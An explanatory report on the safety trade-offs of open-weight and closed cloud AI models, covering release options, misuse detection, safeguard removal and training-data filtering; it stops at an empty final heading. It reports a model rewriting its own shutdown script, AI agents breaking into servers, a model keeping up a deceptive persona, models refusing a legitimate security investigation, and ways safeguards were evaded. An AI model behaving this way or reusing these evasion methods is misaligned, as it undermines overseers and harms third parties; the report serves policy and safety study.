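# Open-weight and closed cloud AI models: the safety trade-offs, and the argument that users accept the risk of errors

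## How open-weight and cloud models differ

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone may download, run and modify, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. A closed cloud model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. People use it over the internet without receiving the weights, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed cloud model, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model.

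A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and withdraw a faulty version. If it publishes the weights, outsiders can examine the model, adapt it and keep using it whatever the developer decides, but so can people who intend harm. Both kinds of model make mistakes, and some people defend deploying them by arguing that users know this and accept the risk.

### Weights and what it takes to run them

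To produce text, a language model's software splits the user's request into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into numbers. It combines these with the model's weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every token that could come next. It picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its own model, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The calculation for each token uses only 104 billion of the weights, but the machine must keep them all available. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the download takes up 1.56 terabytes.

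The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the finished weights can use the model without paying to train it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to improve a model's legal drafting, and speakers of a minority language might use it to make a model usable in that language. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can also undo earlier training, including the training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something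 else, and warns that standard evaluations often miss the change.

A model's weights are only a file, so someone has to supply the computer, the software that runs the model, and any user accounts, filters and records. Much of the difference in safety between open-weight and cloud models depends on who supplies these.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a health app how much of a common painkiller she can safely take. The app's maker buys access to a closed cloud model. It is the deployer, the company that builds a model into a product, and it receives her question first. It can read and store the question, block it, or add its own instructions, such as to recommend a pharmacist in every answer.

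The app then sends the text through the API to the host, the company that runs the model and, in this case, also developed it. The request carries a key that identifies the deployer's account. The developer can now read and record the question too, and can filter the text and reject it before the model processes it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists tracking users and limiting their number of requests among the controls that this form of access allows.

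If the question passes, the model runs on weights that the developer has chosen. It may refuse to answer, since developers train models to decline some requests, and a question about dangerous doses might well be one of them. A second filter can check the answer before the woman sees it. Neither she nor the deployer can alter the weights. The deployer can sometimes order fine-tuning through the API, but the developer carries out the training. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer can oversee or forbid such fine-tuning. The developer can also replace the model for every user at once, whether or not they notice.

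The drawback of this supervision is that the woman's medical question is now on other people's servers. Governments have objected to this. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as having blocked or banned the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on government devices because of how it managed data. The objection applied to the app, whereas an office that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own machines need not send the company anything.

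In the second route, the woman's clinic downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing models. Hugging Face can record the download and remove the model from its site, but once the files are on the clinic's computer, neither Hugging Face nor the developer is involved in how the clinic uses them. The question is processed on the clinic's own machine, and only the clinic can read, record or block it. No filter checks the question or the answer unless the clinic installs one. The clinic can also fine-tune the model as it likes. If the developer discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version, it cannot make the clinic install it.

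Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that with an open-weight model the safeguards "are gone". This is immediately true of filters that run on the developer's server, because they aren't part of the download. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are part of it, and they last until somebody removes them. How much work that takes is an empirical question.

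### The range of release options

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, arranged the releases of 2018 to 2022 along a gradient of six levels, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. The options that matter most for safety are these:

| Release option | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do | Example |
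|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | An app or website | See, filter and record requests; replace the model | Midjourney |
| API access | A channel for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same, and close the accounts of particular customers | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Access for vetted researchers | Early or deeper access under an agreement | Choose the researchers and end their access, if the weights stay on its servers | OpenAI's outside partners on GPT-2 |
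| Gated download | The weights, once the developer approves an application | Choose the first recipients | LLaMA (2023) |
| Open weights | The weights, without an application | Set licence terms; publish newer versions | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 |
| Full release | Weights, training data and code | Publish newer versions | GPT-J |

The first options in the table belong to what researchers call structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this as the developer offering a capability through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. All three powers weaken sharply once the weights leave the server, even if the developer chose the recipients carefully. Solaiman judges gated downloads unreliable because researchers share files and passwords within their circles, and the developer cannot fully monitor them. She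 still considers the gate a useful barrier, since it makes casual copying harder.

Developers who release a model's weights have already given up most of their control over it, so full release reduces that control only slightly further. Full release does help outsiders explain what the model does. CSET notes that access to the training data may help explain a model's outputs, and that replicating a model requires almost all of its components. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, developers seldom release this much. Few of the models described as "open source" therefore fit the term, which comes from software and implies the freedom to study and rebuild the whole.

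Many open-weight models come with licence conditions, but these bind only people who respect them or whom the developer can sue. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models, whose terms prohibited military use.

### Open weights on a commercial host

"Open" describes who may hold the weights and "cloud" describes where the model runs, so a model can be both, and many are. Hardly anyone owns a machine that could run Kimi K3, but companies can rent access from a host instead of buying one. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

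If the woman's health app used one of these hosts, the host would receive her question much as the provider of a closed cloud model would. It could read, store, filter or refuse the question, and could close the deployer's account. Moonshot would not have these powers and would normally see nothing. A customer turned away by one host can try another that offers the same weights with looser rules, or run the weights without a host. Filters on a commercial host can therefore protect that host's users and catch careless abuse there, but they cannot stop a determined person from using the model.

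Moonshot's K3 licence requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. This gives Moonshot a chance to negotiate terms with larger hosts, but it has no effect on someone who downloads the files and ignores the licence.

A safety result for a hosted service may not hold for the same model after download, because the host's filters can affect how the model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The exact ratio deserves little weight, since this is a news report of a single evaluation and doesn't give the number of trials.

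### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Developers have moved back and forth along this range. In 2019 OpenAI released four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, while the company and outside partners studied possible harms. Solaiman found that restricted access became more common afterwards, especially for the more powerful language models of large companies. Staged releases did not always go as planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked twelve days later.

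Meta had the same difficulty with a restricted download. In February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on the forum 4chan, and the files spread through file-sharing networks. That July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for general download under its own licence.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with very few conditions. Inc. Russia explains that this allowed firms to run R1 on their own machines and cloud companies to sell access to it independently of DeepSeek. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b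 and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI itself fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes and reported that the resulting versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

Moonshot opened the API for Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, which made K3 the largest open-weight model in the world, according to WAM's *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). It scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks. However, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that an independent British test placed it far behind them in cyber capabilities, so a high general score did not mean equal ability in a dangerous field. Also in July, more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

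Under a policy of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek approves models separately for use on its own servers and for download. Before publishing a model's weights, it will test the model without the server's filters and compare it with existing models in the fields of cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The comparison addresses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If the model is weaker than the best downloadable model in a field, the ordinary procedure applies. If it matches or beats that model, DeepSeek requires further safeguards and the approval of its ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, the company must also document a safety margin below critical thresholds. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not committed itself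 to publishing these analyses in full, which limits outsiders' ability to check them. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company has not withheld any model so far.

### Misuse, error and accepted risk

The question about painkillers can lead to harm in several ways, which people debating open and closed models often fail to distinguish. If the model gives too high a dose and the woman follows it, she is harmed by an error in an answer she asked for. If a nurse asks on a patient's behalf and passes on the wrong dose, the same error harms a third party, someone who neither chose nor used the model. If a man asks because he wants to poison a relative, a correct answer helps him do it. This is misuse, which is harm that a user intends and the model helps cause.

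Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and add a third category of systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. These categories sort harms by cause, but who bears the harm also matters for consent. As developers connect models to tools and let them act, more third parties are exposed to harm. For example, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face had not asked those agents for anything.

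How a developer releases a model affects each harm differently. The main concern about published weights is misuse, because a user can remove the safeguards and run the model without anyone else seeing the requests. Errors occur in both open-weight and closed models. The developer of a closed model can correct a known error for all users at once. Someone running an open-weight model can correct the error without waiting for the developer, but may never hear about it.

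According to the argument from accepted risk, a company may offer a model before it is close to faultless because all models make mistakes, developers say so openly, and adults who keep using a model after the warning have accepted the risk of errors. It is disputable whether users understand this risk and accept it freely, but even if they do, they can accept it only for themselves. The woman may have agreed to rely on a fallible model, but the nurse's patient did not. The poisoner's relative did not agree either, and in that case the model's answer was correct, so its fallibility did not cause the harm. The argument therefore does not address the main objection to publishing weights, which is about misuse. At most, it can justify exposing consenting users to errors that harm the users themselves.

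## How cloud providers detect and stop misuse

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers has several chances to stop misuse. It can check who opens an account, train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers with separate software, and look for patterns across many conversations. When it finds abuse, it can close the account and inform the authorities. These safeguards use different information, so a user who gets past one may still be stopped by another.

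Nearly all the public evidence on how well cloud providers detect and stop misuse comes from the providers themselves. They publish threat reports about misuse they have found, but outsiders cannot inspect the conversations or count the cases the providers missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Such reports can show that a safeguard worked or failed in a particular case, but not what share of all misuse the safeguards stop.

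### Account and identity checks

When someone opens an account, the provider usually sees an email address, a means of payment and the network address of the connection. These details help it enforce rules about who may use the service, such as Anthropic's policy of not selling access to its Claude models in China. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual may also have to show a government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie, and an organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number as well. Signs of abuse, such as resale of access or a connection from an unsupported country, can trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

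A provider can verify a customer's passport without learning what they plan to ask, and someone else may be using the account. In one case from the same threat report, criminals attacked other organisations for about three weeks using an API key stolen from a company, so their requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

Resellers add to the problem by opening accounts in bulk with false identities or stolen cards and selling access to people the provider would turn away. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its customers' traffic together. Closing one of these accounts achieves little if the network can easily replace it, so identity checks help mainly by making accounts harder to replace.

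### Refusals trained into the model

A model can refuse a dangerous request using only the current conversation, and it can respond to the meaning of the request even if the user avoids obvious keywords. It cannot verify who is asking, see that person's other conversations, or find out what happens to its answer.

Attackers exploited these limits in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers disguised their purpose and split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the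 tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Claude's mistakes hindered the attackers. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results. This was luck, and a more accurate model would have been more useful to them.

A fraud case shows the same blind spot. In April 2026, an app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and over two weeks these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation showed how the apps made money from the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model's intermediate reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

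### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category, such as help with making a chemical weapon. The provider sets the likelihood at which the classifier blocks the exchange or raises an alarm. The classifier runs separately from the main model, so a user who gets the main model to answer a harmful request must still get the answer past the classifier.

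An earlier Anthropic system screened requests and answers separately, and testers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a classifier that judges the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000, which is about half the rate, though a rate based on two cases is very uncertain.

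The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old system, so the researchers used two checks. The first takes little compute and screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines only those that look suspicious. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second check. In the final version, the first check uses numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. Only whoever runs the model has these numbers, so a deployer who buys access through an API could not add such a check itself.

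In a trial on live traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single technique that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, which sells the product, and the test covered only eight questions. They write that no defence is perfectly robust, and expert testers outside the main programme defeated an intermediate version with substantial effort and automated tools.

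Even an accurate classifier can only analyze text, which often does not show intent. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, but does not claim that they meant any harm. In one, a researcher spent weeks planning work on a bird flu virus adapted to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models blocked such work, so all of it took place on Anthropic's weakest models, which by the company's estimate gave mostly clerical help.

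In another case, the classifier did not intervene when a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, had largely medical stated aims and proceeded almost unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from copying known weapons, not to judge new research by specialists. It banned the accounts in those two cases in May 2026, formally for evading its regional restrictions rather than for biological misuse.

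### Patterns across conversations

Providers can detect some misuse only by comparing many conversations, which requires stored records of what people asked, when, from where and how they paid. The clearest example is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distil someone else's model through the API, without obtaining its weights.

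In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. One typical prompt asked for careful data analysis with the reasoning written out, and was suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign was already well under way.

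These remain allegations, and Fortune (2026) reported them as such. They come from a competitor that also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time it published. OpenAI, which also competes with them, lent the allegations some support by making a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, according to Just Security.

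Detection did not end the practice. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba alone exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026, and when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. If the accusations are true, other companies can copy some of a model's abilities even when its developer keeps the weights secret. Anthropic adds that its safeguards do not carry over to the copy. This matters for open-weight models because several of the accused companies publish their weights.

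Comparing records also helped in one of the biology cases. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. The work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

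The investigation also showed the limits of this layer. Part of the platform's traffic ran through a service with zero data retention, which means nobody keeps the content of conversations, so investigators cannot search it for patterns. The platform's developer also programmed it to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic could not stop the research by preventing its own model from helping.

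OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI investigates may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each provider sees only part of it. Sharing information between companies helps fill the gaps. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that OpenAI began investigating a scam operation based in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp.

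### Suspension and reports to authorities

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans limited further damage, but the attackers had already broken into some of their targets before their sustained activity triggered the alarm.

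A ban may not last, either. The operator of the biology platform regained access to Claude within days. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. Before Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation software that it could use without Claude.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic has analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million accounts banned for all kinds of violation in the second half of 2025. These numbers measure enforcement, and they could rise because misuse grew, detection improved, or resellers opened more accounts.

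Providers also report some crimes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material. Most of them, 12,614, came from matching files against digital fingerprints of known material. Such matching is much easier than recognising a dangerous research plan, because the provider already knows what it is looking for.

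### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| Conversations | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 |

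Of the 10,095 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 0.9%. The provider therefore flags about 105 harmless conversations for each malicious one it catches. The classifier makes the right decision on 99.9% of harmless conversations, but there are 100,000 times as many of them as malicious ones, so even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing the whole batch takes about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find 95 malicious conversations. The provider could raise the score needed for an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but let more malicious conversations through. It could also add another automatic check. If that check kept 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, which would take about two working days to review.

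That result assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But both may flag a vaccine researcher's questions for the same reason. They would then repeatedly flag the same people by mistake, and the second check would remove far fewer false alarms than calculated.

### The cost to ordinary users

Nearly all of those 10,000 false alarms involve people who did nothing wrong, and reviewing an alarm means reading what the person wrote. The woman who asked how much of a painkiller she could take with her blood thinner might be one of them, because a poisoner might ask a similar question about dangerous doses. A reviewer could clear her quickly but would have to read about her health to do so.

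The access that lets a provider detect misuse also exposes legitimate users' private material, such as a law firm's drafts or a patient's questions. The providers' threat reports show how much they can learn. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. From these requests, Anthropic could tell that one customer was analysing surveillance camera footage of a particular person, and that another, an engineer, had included working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Neither had chosen to send anything to Anthropic. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation that used ChatGPT to edit its internal work reports, which revealed how the operation tried to stay hidden.

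Governments can also obtain stored records. Anthropic says that a US agency may ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and that national security law allows the government to demand the content of conversations. It reports receiving between 0 and 99 national security demands in 2024.

Identity checks add another kind of sensitive data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, an outside company, Persona, turns the user's selfie into a face template and compares it with the ID. Anthropic says Persona holds the images and that Anthropic does not use them for training. Users still have to trust both companies, and some will not. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped the plan after users objected.

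A customer can avoid some of this exposure through zero data retention, but the provider then loses the history it needs to recognise patterns of misuse. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data. The biology platform case supports this, although Anthropic is describing its own failure to see what happened there, and others cannot check how much the missing records would have revealed.

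Blocking exchanges without waiting for review also disrupts legitimate work. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a provider would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million exchanges, and at the older rate of 0.38% it would refuse 38,000. Most users would never notice, but virologists and security specialists would meet refusals far more often than average. CBS News reports that closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's attempts to investigate the attack on its own servers.

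A wrongful suspension can harm a user more than a refused answer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 42,000 bans, or 11% of the number of appeals. In the first half of 2025, it received about 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3%. These figures do not show what share of all bans were mistaken, since many people never appeal.

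To reduce such errors in biology, Anthropic proposes to offer its most capable models through programmes for trusted users that check both the person and their institution. A verified virologist could then get answers that the provider would refuse to give a stranger. The provider would rely less on guessing intent from text, but the checks could shut out independent researchers and small laboratories that have no well-known institution to vouch for them.

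## Which safeguards last once weights are downloaded

Downloaded weights come without a cloud service's classifiers, conversation records and account bans. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can run them without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) still describes such tools as valuable. Trained refusals come with every copy, but people can remove them cheaply and with little loss of the model's other abilities.

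Tamper resistance is researchers' term for the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from downloaded weights. They measure it in money, tokens of training text, or fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. The difficulty depends largely on whether the model learned to withhold dangerous knowledge or never acquired that knowledge.

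### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

Developers train a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and picks up facts and skills from it. During post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus may therefore still contain the explanation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a wrapper around abilities that remain underneath.

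Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous information in the model, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal to get it. If the model never learned that information, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. This is the reason for filtering the training data, which means removing documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

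O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch to test how well filtering training data works. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers tried to filter out knowledge related to biological weapons, such as how viruses spread or how to modify them. They used this fairly harmless material as a stand-in for truly dangerous instructions.

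A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. A classifier could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. For most of the training, the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they dropped everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents. They used the classifier only in one version of a short final phase. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

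To measure what the filtered models did not know, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing among four options would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They also showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, although the researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

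The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge.

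The defence failed when the researchers put the missing knowledge in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for some of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. But human experts are better than laypeople at finding and using technical information, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same holds for models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

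### What it costs to restore missing knowledge

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning are cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs around $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

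O'Brien and colleagues also concede that computing power is a small obstacle for an attacker, but think the training text may be a larger one. They say the datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create, and expect truly dangerous material to take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has established how much of this material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

This obstacle largely disappears if the missing data are public. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words and help scientists predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left certain viral data out of training as a safeguard. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins, which made them worse at predictions about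 viruses but barely affected their other predictions. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, but the filtering protected unevenly. At the largest size, retroviruses were the only family of viruses for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the model worse at predicting the effects of mutations.

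### More selective filtering

Removing whole documents from training data also removes useful knowledge. A blocklist could discard a general article on cell biology because two sentences mention a dangerous virus. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to suppress medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. When both methods suppressed medical knowledge equally, removing tokens harmed biology knowledge less than removing documents.

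Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model tested, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Token-filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model has to know a dangerous subject to recognise and decline it.

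Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

That was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining. On medical questions, the method's advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. The method looks promising because its advantage over ordinary filtering grew with model size, but even the largest model in the study was tiny compared with Kimi K3.

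### What filtering cannot remove

Filtering appears to work best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general conduct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss models that were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones after their developers filtered toxic text from the training data. They suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request, so removing examples of such behaviour does not make it impossible.

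Computer security poses another difficulty because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A filter that removes knowledge of attacks may therefore also make the model useless for defence. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and conclude that success may depend on details of the filter that developers seldom publish.

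Bengio and colleagues consider filtering training data promising for open-weight models, but say it is expensive on very large datasets, makes errors and can lower the quality of the remaining text. Filtering also removes dangerous knowledge for everyone, including a virologist with good reasons for asking. One proposal is to confine this knowledge to a small part of the model during pretraining and delete that part before publishing the weights. The developer could keep a complete version on its own servers for trusted users. Researchers have so far demonstrated this method only in small models.

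### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering can't help a developer that has already finished pretraining, and starting again is expensive. Developers can instead use unlearning to try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One common method trains the model so that its internal calculations become meaningless on dangerous subjects but stay the same on others. A related technique, circuit breaking, diverts the calculations away from those that would normally lead to a harmful answer.

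Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards in a model's weights harder to undo. In some versions, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Ideally, removing the safeguards would take nearly as much work as training a new model.

These methods have often performed better in the papers that introduced them than in later tests. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but other teams usually break them within several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples. Even so, Casper said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best post-training defences withstand at most a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred, and called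 progress in the field very limited.

Unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. The inventors of a defence also usually test it against a narrow range of attacks, often similar to the ones they trained it to resist, so another team may break it by changing the data or the size of each training step. Defences that hold up better often damage the model's general knowledge or make its writing less fluent. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known tamper-resistant method partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted tampering weakly and damaged the model's abilities.

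In the experiments, filtering alone could not stop models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking made them less able to use it. No combination of safeguards tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

### Testing whether a safeguard lasts

A developer that tests only the finished model learns how it behaves before anyone changes it. For an open-weight release, testers also need to attack the safeguards with full access to the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not describe such tests. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's report on gpt-oss.

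A convincing test would involve people who did not design the safeguard and can choose their own methods. It would also cover changes that users make for convenience, such as rounding the weights to save memory or merging two models, which Casper and colleagues warn can also weaken safety. The testers should report how much text, computing and expertise each attack took, because the number of steps alone is a poor guide to who could carry it out.

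Even if every attack in a thorough test fails, someone may find a successful one after the model's release. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore recommend treating estimates of the remaining risk as more uncertain for open-weight models than for models behind an API.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety by accident

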